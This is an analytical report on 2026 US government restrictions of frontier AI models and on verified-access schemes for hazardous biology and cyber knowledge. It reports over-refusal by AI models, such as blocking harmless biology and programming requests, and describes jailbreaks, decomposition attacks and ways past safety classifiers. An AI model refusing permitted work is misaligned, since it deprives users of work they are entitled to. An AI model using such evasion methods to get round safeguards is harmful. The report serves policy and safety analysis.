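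Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Officials reportedly also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

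Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process for doing so.

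Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic had not mentioned this on 12 June, but every model it tested could do the same. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk unique to Fable 5. The public evidence favours Anthropic, although the company ran the main tests itself and the government may have had intelligence that it could not disclose.

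### Whether using a model counts as an export

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

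The second ground fits badly, because the licence requirement covered foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send a prompt and receive an answer, but never see the source code or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export controls. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its existing powers may not be enough.

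The department could reply that foreign laboratories can partly copy a model by training their own on its answers (distillation). But the export rules already let companies give foreigners in the United States a compiled program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct its source code. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

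### The restricted releases of 26 June

Two White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June by offering GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a small group of partners.

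Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI named. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer.

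OpenAI said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wider release. OpenAI assessed that Sol could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

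Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to a group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Lutnick had written that the model could go to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, but Fatimah (2026) wrote in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies the government would select.

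The four steps gave the government different degrees of control:

| Step | Legal basis | Binding? | Who chose the users? | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the order of 2 June | Executive order | No | Developer and government together | None; the threshold for models is classified |
| Directive of 12 June | Export-control law | Yes | Commerce Department | Nationality and residence |
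| Return of Mythos 5 | Exemption from the directive | Yes | Government approved the partners | None |
| Preview of GPT-5.6 | None; a request | No | Government approved them, according to news reports | None |

For four days, Anthropic could offer Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, but not Fable 5. This is understandable, because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, while Fable 5's safety depended on safeguards that had to work against anyone.

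### How the limits ended

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Politico, quoted by 9to5Mac, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing.

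Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which was a drawback of the settlement for users.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had approved the launch: "No such permission is required or granted." This accurately describes the June order, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market and had good reason to treat a request as more than advice. Politico had also reported that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, a request its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

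The White House completed the voluntary framework in August. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs and limits on which employees can use them. These controls address the risk that someone involved in the review leaks or misuses a model before its release.

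*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework does not apply to open-weight models. These were less capable than the best closed models, but the exemption covers systems like Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce the behaviour that had led to the directive. The government also helps review applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access.

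### Nationality as a condition of access

A nationality rule is hard to apply to a service whose customers are mostly organisations. Anthropic may know that a bank is American without knowing the citizenship of each analyst who uses the bank's account. Checking passports would not be enough, because the legal definition of a foreign person excludes lawful US residents. So a French engineer could use the model as a lawful US resident, but not while working from Paris for the same company.

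The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would add a check that existing vetting rarely needs, since neither a security certificate nor a company registration shows a person's citizenship. The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

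The letter of 26 June dropped the nationality test for these employees and for foreign staff at approved partners. In effect, the government went back to trusting organisations to supervise their own people. This is more practical, and probably safer than it sounds, because a vetted employer knows much more about a foreign engineer than a passport shows. But the approved organisations were all American, so a company's nationality still mattered.

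Nationality is relevant if the fear is that a foreign intelligence service will use a model. It is a poor guide to misuse in general, since the test would have admitted an American criminal and excluded a security engineer at a Canadian hospital. A rule limited to the countries named in the military-intelligence regulation would have been better targeted at foreign intelligence services, although an agent of one of those countries could still have used an account in another country.

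### Withdrawing a model and withdrawing a grant

When one customer misuses a model, the developer can close that customer's account without affecting anyone else. Closing accounts doesn't help if the safeguards are at fault, because other customers can use the same jailbreak. In that case, withdrawing the whole model is a reasonable emergency measure if the jailbreak is serious and there is no quicker fix.

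The two reported fears about Anthropic's models needed different responses. A jailbreak of Fable 5 was a reason to fix or suspend Fable 5. If a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, the obvious first step was to find and close the accounts it was using. The directive treated both models alike, and Mythos 5 users who had passed Anthropic's checks lost access because of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

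The ban hurt cyber defenders, among others. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a letter in which more than a hundred executives complained that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". Stamos, who organised an open letter with nearly 150 signatures, told Axios that the precedent would discourage defensive research with American models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Older models remained available, and some American Glasswing partners reportedly kept access to Mythos Preview, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

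The limits on GPT-5.6 caused less disruption because they came before the launch. Customers waited about two weeks for a new tool, but nobody lost one they had already built into their work. This is a good argument for testing models before release, even for people who think the June directive was a mistake.

### The state as gatekeeper

The US government can learn and do things that a developer can't. Its intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to obtain a model, and the NSA can test the model against secret attack methods. Officials can also compare models from competing companies, which wouldn't readily give each other early access. The government can also compel a company to act or prosecute a user, whereas a developer can usually do no more than close an account.

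These advantages don't ensure that the government will use its power evenly. It gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI a request, while Anthropic was suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a security risk. The difference may reflect timing, since Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not, but outsiders can't tell without published criteria. Trump has also suggested that the government might own stakes in leading AI companies, which would give it a financial interest in whose models it approved.

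Four members of the House from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the missing explanations (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted to know what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities and who could restore access. Representative Lori Trahan complained separately that appointees were "deciding who's in and who's out" without a law or a process.

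The August framework did little to answer them. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it, and CBS News (2026) reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Some secrecy is justified, because a published cyber test could help developers train models to pass it and show attackers what to look for. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classified criteria let the government widen or narrow its reviews without notice.

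It was also unclear whom a company should approach. The White House had not put one agency in charge, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the programme amounted to "soft compliance", since a company could not really refuse once the White House considered its model a risk.

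Allies had even less influence. On 30 June, Glasswing members outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5. Britain's AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet the directive, as worded, covered AISI too. When American and European power companies use the same software, a flaw in it endangers both, so keeping the best tool for finding that flaw from the Europeans could leave Americans exposed as well.

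## Proposals to open hazardous knowledge only to verified users

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes matching each sensitive subject with a relevant credential, rather than sorting people by nationality as the directive of June 2026 did. It starts from a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need the answer, but so may someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system. Both would ask in the same words, as attackers and defenders can in cybersecurity.

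### Content categories and credentials

Under the proposal, AI companies and subject experts would sort hazardous topics into content categories. In Wybitul's example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone. Protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate, such as official permission to work with dangerous pathogens.

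The categories are meant to be narrow. Work with a dangerous pathogen involves obtaining, growing and purifying it, and using special equipment, and experts would rate each step separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial precedent, since it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. But some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that ordinary research also needs, and no category would separate those projects from ordinary research.

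Wybitul puts the one-off cost of a basic identity check at under $2 per user and cites commercial services such as Stripe Identity, though the paper's reference gives Stripe's price as starting at $2. Either amount is trivial for a large AI company, but it covers only the middle category, where the check mainly deters people and leaves a record for investigators. Someone would still have to examine biosafety certificates from many countries, and Wybitul doesn't estimate that cost. Researchers in countries with no equivalent certificate would need manual approval.

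Suppose a student without a certificate asks the question about surface proteins. The model begins an answer, and the system classifies the text so far as high-risk. The system then checks for a certificate, finds none, withholds the answer and tells the student what is missing. If the category were uncertain, the system could log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before releasing it. In either case, the system does not treat the student's stated purpose as evidence.

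If a company asks for credentials only where its model already refuses, honest users can only gain. Safety doesn't suffer as long as the checks stop nearly all the attackers the model would have refused. Wybitul also wants to stop decomposition attacks, in which somebody splits a forbidden request into questions that look harmless. That is harder on honest users, because the company has to require credentials for questions it now answers freely.

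To estimate the burden of verification, Wybitul searched the topics of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for words related to pathogens. Even if every matching conversation required verification, only 0.85% of the total would be affected. However, the data came from Claude's free and Pro plans, which probably under-represent professional laboratories, and the burden would fall almost entirely on people who study biology.

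Anthropic later tried something close to this worst case, with no way for users to verify themselves. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that at launch the company blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 and sent them to a weaker model, Opus 5. It expected this to frustrate honest users. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly for everyday questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

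### Expert modules

A system has to identify the subject of an answer before it can check the user's credentials. Wybitul's most original suggestion is to build this step into the model with expert modules, small parts of the network that each hold the knowledge of one hazardous subject.

The developer would first remove the hazardous subjects from an existing model, a process called unlearning. It would then train a new model to imitate the cleaned one (distillation) and give the new model an empty module for each subject. Training changes a network through small corrections, called gradients. In a technique called gradient routing, the developer would send the corrections from virology examples only to the virology module, so that the rest of the network never learned the material. The model would also learn to activate each module only when writing about that module's subject.

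A request would then pass through five steps:

1. The user asks about a virus, and the model starts to answer because its training has made it helpful.
2. The model activates its virology module to get the knowledge it needs.
3. A separate mechanism outside the model detects the activation.
4. That mechanism checks the company's database to see whether the user may have virology knowledge.
5. If the user may not, the mechanism stops the model. Otherwise the answer continues.

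This design is attractive because an attacker who evaded detection by keeping the virology module switched off would also lose access to the virology knowledge. With an ordinary classifier, which is often smaller and less capable than the model it guards, an attacker may be able to phrase a request in a way that the model can interpret but the classifier can't.

Wybitul calls the method "entirely theoretical", though researchers have tested some of its components. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gradient routing worked better than filtering the training data in simple settings where some examples were mislabelled, but it might reduce a model's general abilities. The paper also notes a dispute over whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it.

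Tests of a related method, leaving hazardous data out of training, give more reason for caution. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews work on ESM3, a protein design model whose developers had removed hazardous sequences from its training data. Testers who supplied fragments of known hazardous proteins often got the model to reconstruct the rest. A language model with its virology module switched off might similarly reconstruct some virology from its remaining knowledge of biology.

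### Three places to put the boundary

A developer can put the boundary in a classifier around one model, in a separately trained model, or in a module.

| Boundary | Likely errors | Main cost | What a stolen account yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier around one model | It blocks harmless questions near the line and misses disguised ones | A second system that checks every exchange, and delays for honest users | The full model's help in every category open to the owner |
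| Separately trained model | The public version is weaker at harmless science too, while approved users may get more than they need | Training and maintaining several models | Everything the approved model will do |
| Removable module | Hazardous knowledge ends up outside the module, or harmless questions activate it | Unproven training methods and possibly a weaker model | Only the subjects open to the owner, if the separation works |

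A classifier is the easiest control to change, as Anthropic's August update showed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that it also lets a company offer its strongest model widely and check permission only when someone asks for something hazardous. But the model always contains the hazardous knowledge, so anyone who gets past the classifier can reach it without stealing a verified user's account.

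A separate model avoids this problem if the public version lacks the knowledge. Wybitul considers the approach impractical because a company might need dozens of versions for different combinations of permissions. OpenAI uses separate models in biology, as it does for cyber work. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model made by training GPT-5.5 further. OpenAI added ability to this restricted model without removing biology knowledge from the public one, so the public model still needs its own safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that without OpenAI's outer safeguards, a later general model occasionally gave hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations.

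With a modular design, a developer could in principle train one model and delete the virology module from the public copy, leaving nothing there for a jailbreak to unlock. Until someone shows that hazardous knowledge stays inside its module in a large model, a classifier remains the more dependable choice, and a developer that used modules would be wise to keep a classifier as well.

None of the three can distinguish an account's owner from someone who has stolen the account. Narrow permissions limit the damage a thief can do, which is a good reason to approve a laboratory for CRISPR protocols without also giving it access to everything about viruses.

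### What BioTIER found

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, has worked out in more detail which biology belongs behind a check. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had 15 specialists write 542 test requests in three sets:

| Set | Requests | Examples | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining dangerous live pathogens, evading the checks on DNA orders | Nobody except vetted researchers who test the safeguards |
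| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Detailed methods for engineering viruses | Verified scientists under institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general facts about risky topics | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues also want developers to remove the first set from training data. They mark requests that involve especially dangerous, regulated pathogens so that developers can refuse them even when they come from verified scientists.

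Under Wybitul's proposal, users with the right credential could access even the highest category, while BioTIER keeps its most dangerous set closed to nearly all verified scientists. BioTIER's rule is safer, since a biosafety certificate is no reason to help someone evade checks on DNA orders. Wybitul's example question about antibodies and surface proteins is general enough that it might well belong in BioTIER's open set. Experts will therefore have to settle many individual cases before different companies' tiers mean the same thing.

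Across the 52 models tested, refusal rates on the two restricted sets ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless requests, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes clustered around subjects close to the boundary between harmless and restricted, such as virology and biosafety. But better safeguards don't always lead a model to refuse more harmless requests. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on the restricted sets rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless requests barely changed.

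Nearly every model failed on one dangerous theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name. It accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted requests that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Under graded access, a system that doesn't recognise a subject as dangerous never checks the user's credentials.

Marshall and colleagues tested only how models treat ordinary users, so they counted a refusal in the middle set as correct. They did not test whether a verified scientist would get the right answers. They also scored whether a model answered, not whether the answer was accurate, and did not try to jailbreak the models. The results are good evidence that models draw the boundary inconsistently, but they don't show that graded access would work.

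The benchmark also shows a limit on what one careful company can achieve. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted requests. Its weights are public, and Chan and colleagues point out that once a developer releases weights, it can no longer monitor users or revoke access. Graded access therefore mainly protects knowledge and skill that open models don't yet have.

Marshall and colleagues name several obstacles to opening the middle set to verified scientists. Users may share credentials, and other people may pose as scientists. Institutions differ in how they oversee research and how well they can monitor it. A company can also verify a user's identity much more easily than their intent.

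### Reviewing the applicant and the use

Google DeepMind's paper proposes a review process that addresses some of these obstacles. The developer would first decide which uses justify access, then ask each applicant to state how they intend to use it, much as universities require scientists to submit plans for dual-use research.

A second check is on the applicant. The paper borrows this from banks, which must establish who their customers are and examine risky ones more closely. An AI company could ask for government identification, search news reports and lists of known terrorists, and check the applicant's past requests for attempts to get around safeguards. Banks may also identify the ultimate owners of an organisation, and doing the same would help AI companies guard against front companies.

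After approval, the developer would compare the customer's requests with their stated purpose. Warning signs include a sudden rise in use, a change of account owner, and connections from high-risk places. The developer would also restrict fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further on their own data, because the added training could restore dangerous abilities.

The paper also suggests penalties for evading the monitoring. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers began to split their payments to avoid the reports, so the law made this an offence. A decomposition attack similarly splits a dangerous request into smaller ones that look harmless. A developer could treat a suspicious series of requests as a violation even if each one is harmless, although a real research project can also look like a series of small steps towards something dangerous.

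### Verified access in biology today

OpenAI already applies parts of this approach. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced OpenAI's specialised biology models in April for qualified American companies, and OpenAI opened them to eligible organisations worldwide in September. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as literature reviews and experiment planning. The Research tier covers frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI has so far given to a limited set of organisations.

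OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers, who have passed a further review. This is sensible, since closer monitoring helps make up for the lighter review. An authorised member of the organisation applies, and a verified owner or administrator must separately accept the terms and activate access. Approval of one university laboratory doesn't extend to the university's other laboratories.

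Another programme relaxes the limits on OpenAI's general models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* restricts customers to the research described in their approved application. The form covers channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders, and a named person who watches for misuse. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access.

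These rules address shared credentials and uneven oversight. But an organisation confirms its internal controls by ticking boxes on a form, so one with weak controls can make the same promises as one with strong controls. As with Daybreak, OpenAI can demand further evidence, and the reliability of the promises depends on how often it does.

Anthropic moved later, and in August its *Expanding support for scientists* reported the first participants in a programme, set up with the US government, to give life scientists its Mythos models. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program now offers approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Anthropic thus still uses its classifiers to separate the tiers of access, whereas OpenAI combines relaxed safeguards with separate models.

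### Identity and intent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) counts the validation of customer information among "wicked problems", which need constant adaptation and have no purely technical solution. Intent is even harder to verify. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, and that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Credential checks therefore tend to select the people most able to use the knowledge, whether to help or to harm.

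A user's conduct may reveal more than a certificate. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide) relays a New York Times report about users who had evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off without knowing whether they were trying to make a weapon. That was reasonable given that a pathogen might have been involved, but a company that acts on suspicion will sometimes cut off a scientist who was only hiding an unpublished idea from competitors.

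## What the cases share, and where phones and models differ

Gatekeepers have judged applicants by their identity, purpose, skill and nationality, while Android grants signature permissions to whoever holds the right key. This table compares how the main cases worked before and after approval.

| Case | Vetting | Checking of use | Withdrawal | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's managed entitlements | The developer, against criteria for the function | App Store review | New builds lose it, installed copies keep it | Support staff; formal review for iPhone and iPad features in the EU |
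| Uber's private entitlement | Probably a decision by senior managers | An outsider found it | After publicity | Not needed |
| Apple's enterprise certificates | The organisation, more strictly than in 2019 | Renewal checks and "continuous evaluation" | Every app signed with the certificate | Negotiation with Apple |
| Google Play's sensitive permissions | The stated purpose and the app's core function | Review of the app and its store listing | The permission or the whole app | Appeal to Google |
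| Android platform keys | Possession of the key | Malware scans | New software on every phone | None |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Identity and intended use | Automated monitoring | One permission, at once | New application; organisations can ask their account team |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Identity, security work and, for higher tiers, skill | Monitoring of stored requests | One tier or all access | New application after seven days |
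| US directive of June 2026 | Nationality and residence | None stated | Two models, for everyone | Lawsuit and negotiation |

Most of these gatekeepers put more effort into vetting applicants than into checking how access is used, but some of the worst failures involved companies that any identity check would have passed. Apple knew who Uber and Facebook were, but outsiders exposed what each company had on people's phones.

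Recourse seems to depend partly on how much disruption a withdrawal causes. Apple gave Facebook a new certificate within days, while thousands of Facebook employees were struggling to work. The individuals who lost Daybreak in August 2026 could only apply again. OpenAI's method was much more precise than Apple's, so its mistake affected few people and put it under little pressure. As gatekeepers get better at narrow withdrawals, they will need formal appeals more, because fewer of their mistakes will be embarrassing enough to force a correction.

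### A small firm applies for Defense Access

Alder Lane Security, an invented company, has six employees who investigate computer break-ins for small businesses. It wants Anthropic's Claude to help analyse malware, so its administrator applies for Defense Access, the lowest tier of the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic aims to decide on the application within two days.

The five questions that an Apple provisioning profile answers about an app also show what this approval settles.

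| Question for an app | Question for Alder Lane | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sign it? | Who may use the access? | The four analysts whom the administrator adds to a workspace |
| What may they sign? | Which jobs does it cover? | Any permitted internal work sent from that workspace |
| Where may it run? | Through which account? | The firm's Console account; its separate Claude account needs its own application |
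| When may it run? | How long does it last? | No published expiry date |
| How may the system entitle it? | Which safeguards change? | Those that block incident response, malware analysis and checks on suspected flaws |

The limits on jobs and duration are much looser than Apple's. A profile covers a particular app, or a family of apps with similar names, and Apple can examine an app before it reaches the public. Access through a workspace extends to whatever its four users later decide to type. Anthropic could narrow that access by having the firm label each job with the systems involved and the dates. A dishonest firm could invent the labels, but investigators could later compare them with what it did.

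An expiry date would also help if someone checked at each renewal whether Alder Lane still does the work it described. Uber apparently kept its entitlement through several renewals because nobody checked.

Suppose a dental practice calls Alder Lane after a ransomware attack. Defense Access permits malware analysis only for internal use, so the approval covers almost none of Alder Lane's paid work.

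To help the dentist, Alder Lane has to register its investigations as a managed service. Anthropic's October instructions required providers of such services to confirm six security commitments and limited their work to systems that the customer owns or operates. Anthropic aims to decide on this registration in about a week. If it meets both targets, Alder Lane can start helping clients about nine days after it first applied, which is too late for the dentist.

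Separate approval for client work is generally sensible, but a single application covering both kinds of use would serve a firm like this one better.

### How errors in vetting add up

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people and companies apply for a tier and 1% of them are malicious. The review stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the others. It therefore admits 10 of the 100 malicious applicants and refuses 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones.

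The review approved 95% of the legitimate applicants, yet about 85% of its 585 refusals are mistakes. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that an applicant is dangerous, and it would be unfair for another company to count it against them.

Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. Suppose they all reapply once and the second review has the same error rates as the first.

| Outcome | One attempt | Two attempts |
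|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants admitted | 10 | 19 |
| Legitimate applicants refused | 495 | About 25 |

Allowing a second attempt lets in nine more attackers and about 470 more defenders. This is worthwhile if an extra attacker does less harm than 52 extra defenders prevent. That may well be true for a tier for analysing malware, but I would not expect it to be true for one for attacking power grids, so the right number of attempts probably differs between tiers.

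Real reviews would be messier than this. An honest researcher who lacks the right document may fail every time, while an attacker may learn from a refusal which document to forge. A reviewer who can see the earlier application should do better than one who can't. Still, some attackers would get in under any plausible numbers, and the developer would have to catch them by monitoring what they do.

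### Who can see the grants

Outsiders can audit part of Apple's system without Apple's help. Apple's technical note on provisioning profiles gives a one-line Mac command that prints the entitlements an app claims. The output doesn't show why Apple approved them, but it can show that an app has an unusual power, as it did with Uber's app.

Access to a model leaves no such trace, because it is a setting on the developer's servers. The public learns about the holders from the laboratories and from the holders themselves. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations in its programme, and Anthropic named the launch partners of Project Glasswing. The security company Escape announced that it had joined OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes on consecutive days. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* promotes what it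 calls the first public map of how the industry uses that programme.

These announcements are a poor substitute for an audit because they come from companies that want customers to know about their access, and a front company would keep its access secret.

Journalists could use a public register to look for front companies, rejected applicants could see whether similar firms had been approved, and clients could check a consultancy's claim to be approved. But attackers could also use it to see whose accounts are worth stealing. The group that reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials had to work out where to look, and a register would save the next group some of that effort. An individual who maintains a small open-source library is much less protected against a targeted attack than a bank is.

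Many security vendors already advertise their membership, so they evidently think the publicity is worth the risk. Their choice is little evidence of the risk to a hospital or a lone researcher. A reasonable compromise would be to name the firms approved to serve customers, since those firms need clients to find them anyway, and publish only statistics about everyone else.

Useful statistics would include applications, refusals and waiting times for each tier, broken down by country and size of organisation. A reader could then see whether small firms wait longer or whether nearly all approvals go to one country. The laboratories could also report how many grants they withdrew, why, and how many they restored. If a category had only two or three members, the laboratory would have to merge it with another to avoid identifying them.

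A single bad grant wouldn't show up in statistics, though. Uber's entitlement would only have added one to Apple's count of approvals. To find a case like that, someone outside the company has to inspect individual files, perhaps an auditor who sees the full list in confidence and picks grants at random. The auditor would need some activity records as well as the application forms, since Facebook's application would have looked fine.

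### A seven-day key and a one-year profile

Until 15 December 2026, an API key for Defense Access can last no more than seven days, while an Apple provisioning profile typically lasts up to a year. These lifetimes aren't directly comparable, because the API key is secret and the profile isn't. The API key lets software use the model, so a thief who copies it gets that access, but a thief can't do much with a profile unless they also have the developer's signing key.

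Short-lived keys are a good defence against unnoticed theft. If someone steals a seven-day key at a random moment, it has three and a half days left on average, compared with six months for a one-year key. Expiry matters much less if the owner notices the theft, because Anthropic's servers can reject the key immediately. An iPhone may go days without checking an enterprise certificate, so on phones an expiry date also helps when revocation is slow.

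But replacing a key doesn't involve a new decision about the customer. Alder Lane could replace its key every week without anyone at Anthropic asking whether the firm had changed owners. When a developer asks for a new profile, Apple at least has a chance to reconsider, though it may not do so. Short-lived keys also don't stop someone who has taken over an administrator's account and can create new keys.

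A developer therefore needs separate time limits for the credential and the approval behind it. The credential should last hours or days, and the developer should review the approval perhaps once a year, or sooner if the customer changes hands. Defense Access will no longer accept API keys after 15 December, which improves the limit on credentials but doesn't set one for approvals.

### Narrow withdrawal, notice and appeal

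A laboratory can withdraw access by cancelling one credential, removing one user, switching off one workspace, moving a customer to a lower tier or closing the whole account. The narrowest step that stops the problem is usually best, since it spares people who did nothing wrong. A wider step makes sense when the organisation itself is the problem. If Alder Lane's director ordered an attack, removing only the analyst who typed the request would not help.

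Deciding how much notice to give is harder. OpenAI gave long notice in a dispute over Cursor, a coding tool that offers several companies' models. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 29 August that it would end Cursor's access after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought the tool's maker. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, which gave 75 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. The individuals who lost access to Daybreak the same month got no warning, though OpenAI had not accused them of anything.

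The two cases aren't quite alike, because Cursor offered ordinary models, while Daybreak offers models with relaxed safeguards. Warning a suspected attacker would give them time to finish the attack, but this reason for withholding notice doesn't apply when a developer changes its rules or discovers an error in its own checks. The developer can then normally give a week or two of notice, with extra monitoring in the meantime.

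Customers may not know that their access has changed, since a model refuses some permitted requests anyway. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises organisations to track how often models refuse their work. A sudden jump in refusals could be a sign that their access has changed, but it could also mean that the developer has updated a classifier for everyone.

Appeals remain poorly defined. OpenAI's general usage policies let users appeal if they lose access over a supposed violation, but ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such policies, notes that the policies don't specify a timeline or the criteria for a decision. Applicants who are refused access in the first place may have even less to go on. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an applicant describes passing the identity check and still being told that the account might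 be ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case or find out what was wrong.

The same person reports that Anthropic had verified them instantly. A researcher wrongly refused by one company can therefore apply to a competitor, which may be quicker than a formal appeal. This works only while the companies judge applicants separately and offer similar models. If they shared lists of people they had refused, one company's mistake would count against an honest researcher at the others too.

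In an emergency, a developer should be able to suspend access temporarily before it has proof, because an attack can be over in hours. Someone other than the person who ordered the suspension could review the evidence within a few days, and access would resume unless the reviewer found a reason to extend the suspension. The customer should learn at least the general reason, which Anthropic's customers didn't get when they lost access to two models under the June directive.

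### Where a model differs from a phone function

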